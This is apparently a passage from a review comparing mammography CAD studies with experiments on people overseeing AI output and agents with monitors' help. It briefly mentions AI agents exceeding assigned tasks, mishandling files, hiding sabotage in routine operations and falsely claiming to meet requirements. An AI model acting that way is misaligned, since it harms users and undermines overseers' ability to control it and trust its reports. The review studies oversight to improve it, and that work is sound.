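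| | iCAD's SecondLook, 14 readers | Hologic's R2 ImageChecker Cenova, 15 readers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the software alone | 75% | 73% |
| Readers' sensitivity, without and with | 49%, 51% | 51%, 53% |
| Readers' specificity, without and with | 89%, 87% | 87%, 86% |
| Readers' AUC, without and with | 0.71, 0.72 | 0.71, 0.72 |
| Ratings that did not change | 97.6% | 98% |

None of the differences in group performance was statistically significant. The software marked about three-quarters of the cancers, but radiologists who could see the marks recalled only about half. So for at least a fifth to a quarter of the cancers, radiologists were shown a correct mark and still did not recall the woman. A standalone test would have suggested that the software could help these readers considerably.

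Differences in study design may explain why Cole's results seem to contradict Taplin's. Cole's radiologists gave their unaided judgment first, so the software could influence only their revisions. Taplin's study used separate sessions, so it could also detect whether radiologists searched less carefully when they had the software. The programs and images also differed, so the design is only one possible explanation.

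Group averages can also hide differences between readers. In Cole's study, four of the 14 radiologists who used SecondLook and four of the 15 who used the Hologic program had statistically significant gains in both AUC and sensitivity. Chance would produce only one or two such results among 29 readers at the usual 5% level, so some radiologists probably benefited. Cole and colleagues found no link between inexperience and these gains, although earlier studies had suggested that CAD helps less experienced radiologists.

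*Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system* compared seven breast radiologists with 13 trainees on 100 sets of images. With the software, sensitivity rose from 81.1% to 84.3% among the specialists and from 75.4% to 78.0% among the trainees. The set contained 30 cancers, so on average each specialist found about 1.0 more and each trainee about 0.8 more. These results do not support the simple rule that only novices benefit. A manufacturer that wants to recommend its software for a particular group would have to test it with that group.

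Some newer software is meant mainly to save time. Innolitics' *PowerLook® Tomo Detection Software* summarises a study of a program that radiologists use during their first reading of three-dimensional mammograms. The study was designed to show that reading was faster and that accuracy did not fall by more than a set margin. Reading time fell by 29.2%, and AUC rose from 0.841 to 0.850. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* for PowerLook warns that the software may miss some abnormalities, so radiologists must still review every image. The benefit therefore depends on radiologists going faster without skipping parts of that review, which may be harder in a busy clinic than in an experiment.

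### Why laboratory results may not carry over

Reader studies contain a much higher proportion of cancers than a clinic would see. In *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence*, seven radiologists read 90 mammograms with missed cancers and only 32 normal ones. Radiologists who realise that cancer is common in the test may read differently, an effect FDA calls context bias. They would have good reason to, because the same finding is more likely to be cancer when cancer is more common. A faint shadow with a 5% chance of being cancer in a screening clinic where 5 women in 1,000 have the disease would have about a 91% chance in a set where half the cases are cancers and the cases are otherwise typical.

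Enrichment also changes how trustworthy the software seems. If a program marks 75% of cancers and leaves two false marks per mammogram, about one mark in six is correct in a set where half the cases are cancers. In ordinary screening, only about one in 530 is correct. Lehman and colleagues make a similar point with an optimistic scenario in which the software reveals one extra cancer per 1,000 women along with 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. A radiologist who sees a correct mark every few cases in a study may take marks seriously there but learn to dismiss them in everyday work.

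Radiologists in a study also know that no patient's care depends on their answers. They may have more time than usual and may lack information they would normally have, such as earlier mammograms. These differences could make them either more or less accurate.

Gur, Bandos and colleagues measured the combined effect in *The "laboratory" effect* (2008). Nine experienced radiologists read mammograms in a laboratory, including some they had read in the clinic. The researchers compared the laboratory recall decisions with the original clinical ones. On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic, and their results there differed less from one another. A laboratory study could therefore understate how well radiologists do without help and exaggerate how much they differ.

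Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, reported a more reassuring result. Ten expert readers in Australia reread mammograms they had reported in the previous five years, with no time limit. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between the clinical and test readings was 0.72 to 0.73 when readers had the patients' earlier images and 0.69 when they did not. Another group read one set twice under identical test conditions, and agreement between the two readings was 0.77, so even a test that perfectly reproduced clinical conditions could hardly have produced much higher agreement. The results were less dependable for individual readers than for the group.

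Sensitivity tended to be higher in these tests than in the clinic, the opposite of what Gur and colleagues found, although the difference was not statistically significant. Soh and colleagues suggest that radiologists in the 2008 study may have done better in the clinic because they had CAD there but not in the laboratory. The higher sensitivity in Soh and colleagues' own tests may be due to how they chose cases. They aimed to give each reader ten cancers that the reader had found in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed, so misses were far more common than in ordinary work. Some misses happen by chance, and a reader who reads the same cases again will find some of those cancers.

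Both studies concern radiologists' accuracy, whereas a reader study of software measures the difference in accuracy with and without the software. If the laboratory changes accuracy equally in both conditions, that difference may still be right. But there are signs that the benefit of software also differs between the laboratory and the clinic. *Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) in the Laboratory and the Clinical Environment*, a conference abstract, reports that the benefit seems much more noticeable in the laboratory, and that most radiologists do not use the software in the clinic as its designers intended. A British evaluation, *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity* (2005), raises the opposite possibility, that radiologists use the software's marks better once they are familiar with them. It did not find a case for adopting CAD in the national screening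 programme, but it called for attention to results from routine use.

### Why regulators still use reader studies

A field test avoids the artificial setting but may need an enormous number of patients. Consider a randomized trial that tries to detect a rise in sensitivity from 80% to 88%, the improvement FDA announced for the ImageChecker. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level, the number of cancers needed in each group is:

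n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.80 × 0.20 + 0.88 × 0.12] / (0.88 − 0.80)² ≈ 326

At 5 cancers per 1,000 women, each group would need about 65,000 women, or 130,000 in total. The researchers would also have to follow them for a year or more to learn which cancers radiologists had missed. A reader study can use a few hundred cases whose outcomes are already known, and it delays no one's diagnosis if the software turns out to be harmful.

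Ordinary clinical records also accumulate slowly, because few of the women examined have cancer. The readers in Soh and colleagues' main study read a median of 6,000 examinations a year. At the rate the study cites, 7 cancers per 1,000 women, a reader at that median would see about 42 cancers a year, and one who reads 2,000 examinations would see 14. It can therefore take years to establish whether a reader meets a national standard or whether training has helped.

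Reader studies can also reveal effects that can't be identified by observation in a clinic. Taplin and colleagues could tell that the software worsened detection of the cancers it left unmarked, because the same radiologists judged each cancer with and without it. In the clinic, nobody knows whether a radiologist who missed an unmarked cancer would have found it without the software.

Studies of people who review AI transcripts with a monitor's help would have to be much larger. If 1 transcript in 10,000 is bad, the same calculation gives about 3.3 million transcripts in each group, and people would have to read all of them. Experiments on human oversight of AI therefore have to use test sets with a far higher proportion of bad cases than reviewers would normally see, and their results need the same caution about enrichment.

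## Experiments on people who check AI output with AI help

Reader studies compare how people perform with and without the software. But a company with an AI monitor can also let the monitor decide alone, which is tempting because human review is slow and expensive. The most useful experiments therefore test the person alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same cases. Most of these experiments involve fact-checking, exam questions or legal documents, and only a few involve the actions of AI agents.

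### The pattern by 2024

CriticGPT, a model OpenAI described in 2024, pointed out flaws in computer code. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people who used it did not outperform the model alone.

A meta-analysis published the same year found a similar pattern across 106 experiments. It reported results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Teams of a person and an AI did 0.64 better than the person alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that teams did 0.46 better than the person when the person was the better of the two, but 0.54 worse than the AI when the AI was better.

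Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated their meta-analysis for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) covered 420 papers and found that teams of a person and an AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, teams scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Part of that shortfall may be an artefact, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be too high by luck. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Teams tended to do better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but this is a correlation across studies and may have other causes.

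### Why adding a person can lower accuracy

Suppose an AI gives a verdict and a person can overrule it. The person helps by correcting the AI's mistakes and does harm by overturning verdicts that were right:

Team accuracy = a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × c

Here a is the AI's accuracy, c is the share of its mistakes that the person corrects, and s is the share of its correct verdicts that the person changes to wrong ones. The team beats the AI alone only if c / s is greater than a / (1 − a). If the AI is right 75% of the time, the person must correct its mistakes at more than three times the rate they overturn its correct verdicts. The ratio must exceed 9 at 90% accuracy and 99 at 99% accuracy. A reviewer who improves on a weak monitor's accuracy can therefore reduce a strong monitor's accuracy, even if c and s stay the same.

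*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect in an experiment with 192 people. Participants answered questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They answered alone first, then questioned an AI model and could revise their answers. The researchers chose the questions so that the model answered exactly three out of four correctly.

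People were right about 55% of the time alone and 71% after using the model, significantly below the model's own 75%. They correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions the model had got wrong (37.5%), but the overall figures imply that they also went wrong on about 18% of the questions it had got right. They therefore corrected its mistakes at only about twice the rate at which they spoiled its correct answers, and would have needed three times that rate to match its accuracy. Even the 72 successes overstate their skill, because in 20 of them the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation and given arguments for it.

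Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. In a second study, participants researched the AI's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

An earlier experiment, by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, was more encouraging. People working with a model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that participants probably did well by relying on their own knowledge where they could and deferring to the model on the rest. The advantage of working this way shrinks as models come to know more than their reviewers.

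### Showing the evidence or the verdict

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how the form of AI help affects people's reliance on it. Online workers with no special skill in fact-checking judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were factually accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from a realistic sample of conversations, and high-quality human raters supplied the reference labels. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote among them 80.6%, and an AI that searched the web 87.7%.

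On the 280 sentences where the AI reported the lowest confidence, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers then gave nine groups of people each a different form of AI help on low-confidence sentences, and gave a tenth group no help.

They defined under-reliance as the rate at which raters were wrong when the AI was right, and over-reliance as aided raters making more mistakes than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. The comparison with unaided raters is needed because some sentences are hard for everyone, so a rater who made the same mistake as the AI may not have copied it.

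| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

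Accuracy improved overall, to 73.3%, only when raters saw the evidence without a verdict. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict gained more when the AI was right, but lost the benefit when it was wrong. If the same is true for monitors, a reviewer may do better with the suspicious commands highlighted than with a score and a persuasive explanation.

The best overall result came when the AI decided the sentences on which it was confident and a majority vote of people with the evidence decided the other 280. This was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help and 87.7% for the AI alone. It is one of the clearer cases of people and AI together doing better than either alone. However, the aided raters worked later than the unaided ones, and many may have had more practice. In a further round, unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7%, the evidence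 no longer helped, and showing raters the AI's verdict with its reasoning and confidence made them less accurate. The results of a single study of reviewers may therefore soon be out of date.

Dividing the work also means that no person would review the AI's confident mistakes. The reported figures imply that these were about 125 of the roughly 236 mistakes it made.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu et al., 2026) proposes a test for this kind of arrangement. A company picks the cheapest rule for sending cases to people that meets a target accuracy, then freezes the rule and checks it on new cases. In the paper's example, two AI agents that audited medical records were 72.8% and 72.5% accurate on their own. To reach 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases, while the other needed them to review 29.6%. The method takes a model of human oversight as an input, so a company would still need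 experiments to measure how well its reviewers perform.

### A test across many tasks

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried to extend these results beyond fact-checking. They drew questions from nine existing test sets covering general knowledge, long documents, factual accuracy and deception. More than 420 online workers took part. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. On the 952 test questions in the main comparison, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and a majority vote of people was right 49.9% of the time.

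The best way of dividing the work reached 69.3%, about four more correct answers than the AI alone, a difference that could easily be chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so there was little to gain. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were. On the deception questions, its confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than guessing. Jain and colleagues' method would not work there, because it relies on the AI being less confident where it is wrong.

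The researchers also tested giving people AI help on the questions where the AI was least confident. People saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. With this help, their accuracy on 122 test questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The AI alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question.

Help raised accuracy by 17.4 points on the questions the AI had answered correctly. On those it had answered incorrectly, the gain was 5.3 points and was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but it does not meet Jain and colleagues' definition, because people did no worse with help than without it. The fact that only one gain was significant also does not prove that the two gains differ. The researchers' qualitative analysis does suggest a problem, because people used a wrong suggestion as a shortcut on tedious questions and tended to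 fix on the first suggestion even when the second was right.

In another condition, the AI split each question into smaller ones and passed people the parts it was unsure of. This added 25 points on questions about long texts but nothing on the deception tests. In those tests, the AI's smaller questions covered the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, but not whether the speaker was behaving suspiciously.

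### Law students reviewing court files

The most convincing gain over unaided people comes from a task outside AI oversight. If the defendant in a debt lawsuit does not respond, the court can rule for the creditor by default, but its staff must first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant that gives a verdict on each of seven requirements and links each verdict to quotations from the file. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant, after 80 minutes of training.

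Students who used the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than students working alone and took about a quarter less time. Both differences were statistically significant. Averaged over the seven requirements, accuracy was about 88% for students alone, 93% for the assistant alone and 94% for students using the assistant. Students using the assistant scored highest on six requirements, and the assistant alone scored highest on the seventh. But the researchers did not show that the aided students' small lead over the assistant was more than chance. Aided students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, although on some files they accepted its wrong verdict where unaided students had judged correctly.

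The largest improvement in catching defects barely showed in overall accuracy. On one requirement, which compares the amount requested with the original complaint, aided students caught about 17 of 18 defects, compared with 11 for unaided students. But the aided students also raised more false alarms, so accuracy rose only from 90% to 91%.

The comparison may have been slightly unfair to the unaided group. After ten minutes the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied, which would have hurt slower reviewers whenever there was a defect. But the students still had more time than the intended users, court staff, who have only about four minutes per case. The court had rejected none of a sample of 92 real requests for failing these requirements, although six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment.

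### Reading an agent's record

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people to decide whether a web-browsing agent had answered a question correctly. In the final experiment, 12 employees of a large technology company each judged four results with the ordinary record of the agent's actions and four with a new display. The display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the relevant step.

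Accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary record and 77.1% with the new display, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The detailed results imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new one did not help them catch more mistakes. But it made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, raising their average rating from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. The display repeated the agent's mistaken claims that it had met a requirement, which may have reassured participants. The experiment did not include an independent monitor, which might have avoided this problem.

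Other work suggests that reading more of the record is not a simple solution. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers said they spot-check rather than review everything. It also cites a comparison of ways to supervise computer-using agents, in which the method had more effect on how often people saw problematic actions than on how well they corrected them.

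### Approving an agent's actions

People who use agents often have to approve actions one at a time. Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission requests, and in August 2026 it reported 97%. These rates do not show how carefully people check, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous. Users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans but only 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans, although plans may also give them more to disagree with.

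Repeated approval may reflect "habit, fatigue, or a need to keep moving", according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking.

Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, which involved 1,053 paid testers, gives direct evidence of fatigue. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The experiment did not test people who could see the monitor's verdict, but its results show how much would depend on who had the final say:

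| Arrangement | Dangerous commands stopped, out of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 143 (13.6%) |
| Monitor alone | 937 (89.0%) |
| Either can block | 943 (89.6%) |
| Person can overrule the monitor's blocks | 137 (13.0%) |

The last two rows are calculations that assume people would ignore the monitor's warning. A real warning would presumably make them more careful, so the last row is a pessimistic case. Still, a person who sees only what the monitor flags can remove false alarms but cannot catch anything it missed, and may let through actions that it had correctly stopped.

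*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) came closer to testing such an arrangement. Its participants, who did not work in software, supervised 18 actions by an imaginary assistant, such as booking travel and sending messages. Seven went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or refused each action. For another group, an AI model allowed eight actions and sent the other ten to the person, including all seven that went beyond the task.

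| Who decides | Overstepping actions blocked | Required actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Person, on all 18 actions (34 people) | 59.6% | 94.1% |
| Model first, then person on the ten it sends (44 people) | 53.9% | 96.9% |
| Model alone, if it blocked those ten | 100% | 73% (8 of 11) |

The last row is calculated from the model's decisions and was not a separate group. People with the model's help blocked no more than people without it, although they answered only ten requests instead of 18. They approved 46.1% of the overstepping actions that the model had sent them, but they also allowed nearly all the required actions that the model alone would have blocked. Whether the person improves the result depends on how much worse it is to let an agent overstep than to stop it from doing its job.

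The result is less alarming because the requests described the action neutrally, with no warning that the model had found it questionable, and because some people may have wanted what the agent offered. In the model's group, 84% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only 30% approved a public post about the trip.

Yan also tested 35 people who wrote their own rules in advance. They chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the overstepping actions referred to them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions to a tired reviewer can make a system less safe, so the best referral rate is below 100%. The decline in Anthropic's experiment fits this argument, but the group in Yan's study that received fewer requests did not block more.

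### How they compare with radiology's reader studies

| Study | Readers | How common bad cases were | Unaided comparison | Did the team beat both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues | Online workers without expertise | AI wrong on 25% | Same people, before help | No |
| Jain and colleagues | Online workers, some with practice | Realistic sample; help tested only on doubtful cases | Separate group | Yes, by dividing the work |
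| Xu and colleagues | Online workers without expertise | AI wrong on 62% of the questions with help | Yes | No clear gain over the AI |
| Worledge and colleagues | Law students, in place of court staff | About as in real files | Separate group | Probably, but not shown for the AI |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Technology employees | Half | Ordinary record of the agent's actions | AI alone not tested |
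| Yan | Members of the public, the intended users | 7 of 18 actions | Separate group | No |
| Anthropic | Paid testers, not working on their own code | One planted command per session | Unaided people only | Team not tested |

Only the court study combined realistic cases, readers with relevant training and a group randomly assigned to work without AI help. But defects in court files are far more common than serious misconduct by AI agents, so even this study provides little evidence of how people perform when almost every case is harmless.

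An unrealistic rate of AI mistakes can also distort trust. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 577 people saw an AI tool fail on 10%, 30% or 50% of examples. The more failures people saw, the less they would pay to use the tool. If a study includes more AI mistakes than reviewers would see at work, they may be more sceptical than usual, and the study would then understate over-reliance.

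Xu and colleagues' study comes closest to the case of a reviewer who sees a monitor's opinion. It included questions from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether people or models can detect sabotage by AI agents. Without help, a majority vote of people was right on 42% of these questions, and the AI was right on 58%. People noticed signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI was better at spotting sabotage hidden in routine operations, so each could in principle catch what the other missed. But the researchers tested AI help on only the least confident tenth of the questions, about ten in all, which is too few to show whether it helped people detect sabotage.

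## Mammography software in general use

Short experiments cannot show how people work with a tool after they have had it for years. Researchers can study long-term use of mammography software because most American clinics adopted it and cancer registries record both the cancers that radiologists found and those they missed. The large studies cover computer-aided detection (CAD) programs in use between 1998 and 2009, which predate the software that researchers have since tested in randomized trials.

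### How the software spread

In 2001, three years after FDA approved the ImageChecker, radiologists used CAD on fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms, according to Lehman and colleagues. Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65, began paying for CAD around that time and raised the payment in 2002. *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010) reports that clinics used CAD on 39% of Medicare screening mammograms in 2004 and 74% in 2008. The number of screening mammograms hardly changed over that period, so the growth came from clinics adding CAD to examinations they were already doing.

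Insurers paid a fee each time a clinic used the software, whether or not it helped find a cancer. By 2015 Medicare paid about $7 per examination, and many private insurers paid more than $20. Lehman and colleagues estimated the national cost at over $400 million a year. Their other figures imply about 25.8 million screening examinations with CAD each year, which would make the average fee roughly $15.50. In Group Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015), one of the study's authors says the estimate is far too low because it assumes that every insurer paid Medicare's $7. At that price, however, the total would be only about $180 million.

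The ASCO Post's *Effect of Computer-Aided Detection in Mammography Screening on Cost and DCIS Diagnosis* reports that CAD cost Medicare about $279 million from 2001 to 2009. Of this, $163 million went on fees, $54 million on further tests and procedures, and $62 million on treating ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early cancer confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous.

Clinics also had reasons other than money to adopt CAD. Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, who led several studies critical of CAD, acknowledged that radiologists had a legitimate fear of missing cancers. Double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, was known to reduce missed cancers, but most practices could not afford a second radiologist. *A review of the current state of the computer-aided diagnosis (CAD) systems* lists better detection, higher profits and the time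 saved by replacing double reading among the factors that encouraged adoption. In 2008, private offices used CAD on 81% of Medicare screening mammograms and hospitals on 70%. The higher rate in private offices is consistent with a financial motive, but the difference is too small to prove one.

### The first comparisons

David Gur and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh published an early comparison in 2004. In their practice, 24 radiologists had read 56,432 mammograms without CAD and 59,139 with it. They recalled 11.4% of women in both groups and found 3.49 cancers per 1,000 examinations without CAD and 3.55 with it.

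The figures from Gur's study suggest that the software had no effect, though they do not rule out the improvement that FDA announced in 1998. That improvement, from about 80 cancers to almost 88, is a rise of about 10%, and the study's confidence interval for the change in cancers found runs from an 11% fall to a 19% rise. HealthDay's *Computers No Better at Detecting Breast Cancer* (2004) reported that the researchers wanted more studies before anyone decided whether CAD saved lives.

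Fenton's first study, in 2007, suggested that CAD could do harm. It covered 429,345 mammograms at 43 facilities in three states. At the seven facilities that began using CAD during the study, the recall rate rose from 10.1% to 13.2% and the number of biopsies rose by about 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the change was not statistically significant, and the number of cancers found per 1,000 examinations barely changed. Fenton and colleagues calculated that clinics would recall about 157 more women, and take biopsies from 15 of them, for each additional cancer they found with CAD.

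Supporters of CAD objected strongly. They pointed out that radiologists had used the software on only 7% of the mammograms and that different radiologists had read the mammograms with and without it, as Yee recounts in *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*. The second objection is weaker for the before-and-after figures, because they come from the same seven facilities. But those facilities saw only 156 women with cancer after they adopted CAD, too few for a precise estimate of sensitivity. Fenton's team estimated that measuring CAD's effect on sensitivity well would require a study of about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with the software.

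Their next study, in 2011, covered 1.6 million mammograms from 90 facilities, 25 of which had adopted CAD. NEJM Clinician reports that recalls at those 25 facilities rose from 8.4% to 8.9% and specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4%. Specificity had fallen by three points in the 2007 study, so the results from the first seven facilities probably overstated the harm. CAD still had no clear benefit. MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* reports no significant change in sensitivity, the number of cancers found, or the share of invasive cancers that were small or at stage I, the earliest invasive stage.

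*Short-term outcomes of screening mammography using computer-aided detection* (2013), also by Fenton and colleagues, used Medicare records for 163,099 women aged 67 to 89. According to Yee, in *Breast CAD's effectiveness questioned again in new study*, women who had CAD had 17% higher odds of a DCIS diagnosis and 10% higher odds of a biopsy, but there was no difference in invasive cancer overall. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.

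One result in that study favoured the software. The odds of stage I cancer were 6% higher with CAD, and the odds of a more advanced cancer were 8% lower. CAD may therefore have helped radiologists find some invasive cancers earlier, although the 2011 study had found no shift toward earlier stages.

### The largest study of digital mammograms

Lehman and colleagues tried to settle the main objections. They used only digital mammograms, because earlier studies had relied largely on film, and they studied 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without CAD. Their data covered 625,625 examinations of 323,973 women from 2003 to 2009, read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities. Registries identified 3,159 cancers diagnosed within a year of screening and before the next mammogram. A cancer counted as missed if the radiologist had not recommended immediate follow-up.

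| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 495,818 | 129,807 |
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Invasive cancers found per 1,000 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| DCIS found per 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Sensitivity of the 107 radiologists who worked both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

Only the differences in DCIS and in the last row were statistically significant. The researchers found no benefit in any subgroup of women defined by age, breast density, menopausal status or time since the last mammogram. The results also did not change when they left out each radiologist's first year with CAD, so inexperience with the software is an unlikely explanation.

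This study is large enough to limit how big any benefit could plausibly be. After adjustment for differences between the women, the confidence interval for the odds of detecting a cancer runs from 40% lower with CAD to 10% higher. Starting from a sensitivity of 87.3%, that range runs from a loss of about seven percentage points to a gain of about one. A gain of eight points would be very unlikely unless the comparison was badly biased. The estimate for cancers found per 1,000 examinations is less precise and is consistent with an increase of up to about 15%.

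All these studies depended on the registries, which include cancers that another hospital diagnosed months after a normal result. Companies that use AI monitors have no equivalent record of misconduct that the monitors missed.

### Studies that favoured CAD

Other studies of routine screening found a benefit. Matthew Gromet of Charlotte Radiology, a practice in North Carolina, reviewed 231,221 mammograms in 2008. *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* reports that CAD made single readers more sensitive with only a small increase in recalls. Gromet considered CAD's benefit comparable to that of double reading.

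An earlier study by Freer and Ulissey applied the sequential design to routine screening of 12,860 women. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* reports that the radiologists found 41 of 49 cancers before they saw the marks. The marks led them to the other eight, which increased the number of cancers detected by 19.5%, while the recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%.

As in sequential reader studies, the radiologists may have been less careful than usual in the unaided reading. If they normally find 45 of those 49 cancers but find only 41 when they expect help, half of the apparent gain only makes up for that loss. Comparisons of separate groups of women, such as those by Gur, Fenton and Lehman, capture both the loss of care and the software's help, but they are more open to bias from differences between the women or clinics.

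### Thousands of false marks for one cancer

Lehman and colleagues' figure of 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each extra cancer comes from a simple calculation. The most optimistic estimates suggested that CAD raised the number of cancers found, normally four or five per 1,000 examinations, by 20%. The figure also implies two to four false marks on each mammogram:

- Extra cancers per 1,000 examinations: 20% of 4 to 5, or about 1
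- False marks per 1,000 examinations: 1,000 × 2 to 4, or 2,000 to 4,000

If radiologists wrongly act on even a small share of those false marks, they recall many women unnecessarily. In Fenton's 2007 study, recalls rose by about 31 per 1,000 examinations. If false marks caused the whole increase, radiologists would have had to act on only about one false mark in every 65 to 130.

In Freer and Ulissey's study, radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks, which is reasonable because nearly all marks are false. But a radiologist who routinely rejects marks may also reject the rare correct one, as happened often in Cole's laboratory study. This could explain why Lehman and colleagues found neither more recalls nor more cancers with CAD. Nobody has directly shown that this happens in routine screening, because the large studies did not report which marks radiologists saw and dismissed.

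### Unmarked cancers and the order of reading

False marks alone would not explain why the 107 radiologists had lower sensitivity with CAD. Lehman suggested that radiologists may depend too much on the software and ignore suspicious areas it leaves unmarked. Taplin's experiment had found this effect under controlled conditions. When Fenton's 2011 study appeared, the radiologist Wendie Berg told Yee that radiologists might have become complacent about subtle masses and asymmetries, which CAD marks less reliably than calcium deposits.

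The types of cancer found fit this account. DCIS often shows up as calcium deposits, and radiologists found more of it with CAD in several of the studies. They did not find a larger number of invasive cancers, which more often appear as masses. The software may have helped radiologists notice calcium deposits while making them less alert to other signs, or it may have been poor at finding masses. The registry studies don't show which explanation is correct.

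A count of all detected cancers would have hidden this pattern, because extra cases of DCIS can offset missed invasive cancers. The operator of an AI monitor could make the same mistake by reporting that the monitor detects more incidents when the extra ones are all minor.

Radiologists may also have departed from the required order of reading. Bonnie Rush, who ran a breast imaging company in San Diego, told Yee that some looked at the marks first, which she thought contributed to excessive biopsies. Looking at the marks first would also give them less reason to search the rest of the breast. Rush's account is plausible, but the large studies did not measure the order of reading, so it is unclear how common the practice was or how much harm it did. If the practice was widespread, it should also have raised recall rates in Lehman's study, but the rate there was 8.7% with CAD and 9.1% without.

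### Payment for use

The payment system explains the spread of CAD better than its lack of benefit. A clinic earns the same fee for each use whether the software finds many extra cancers or none, so the clinic has little financial reason to check whether the software helps. But the fee does not make radiologists read less carefully.

The negative studies did not reduce adoption. Radiology Business reports that 91.4% of digital mammography facilities used CAD in 2008 and 92.3% in 2016, although the researchers who collected the figures had expected a fall. In a 2015 editorial, Fenton argued that Medicare should stop paying for CAD (Imaging Technology News, 2015). FDA's error reports gave no warning either, as there were none for this type of software in the ten years before the 2018 Federal Register notice, according to that notice.

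### How far the comparisons can be trusted

None of these studies assigned women to CAD at random. In Lehman's study, 83% of the examinations with CAD were of non-Hispanic white women, compared with 49% of those without. The researchers adjusted for this and for other differences they could measure, including age and the time since the last mammogram. They could not rule out that clinics used CAD more often on difficult mammograms, which would make the software look worse than it was.

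Comparing each of the 107 radiologists' readings with CAD to the same radiologist's readings without it controls for differences in skill between radiologists but not for differences between their patients. Some of the radiologists worked at one site with CAD and another without. Half of the 107 used CAD for at least 93% of their examinations, so their unaided readings were a small and possibly unusual part of their work.

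This was also a subgroup finding, and Lehman and colleagues advise caution about it. The 107 radiologists read 45,990 mammograms without CAD. At the study's average rate, these would have included only about 230 cancers, so the gap of six percentage points amounts to roughly 14 cancers. The confidence interval for the odds of detection with CAD runs from 71% to 3% lower than without it. The result gives some reason to suspect that CAD made radiologists miss cancers, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for the study's main finding that CAD had no benefit.

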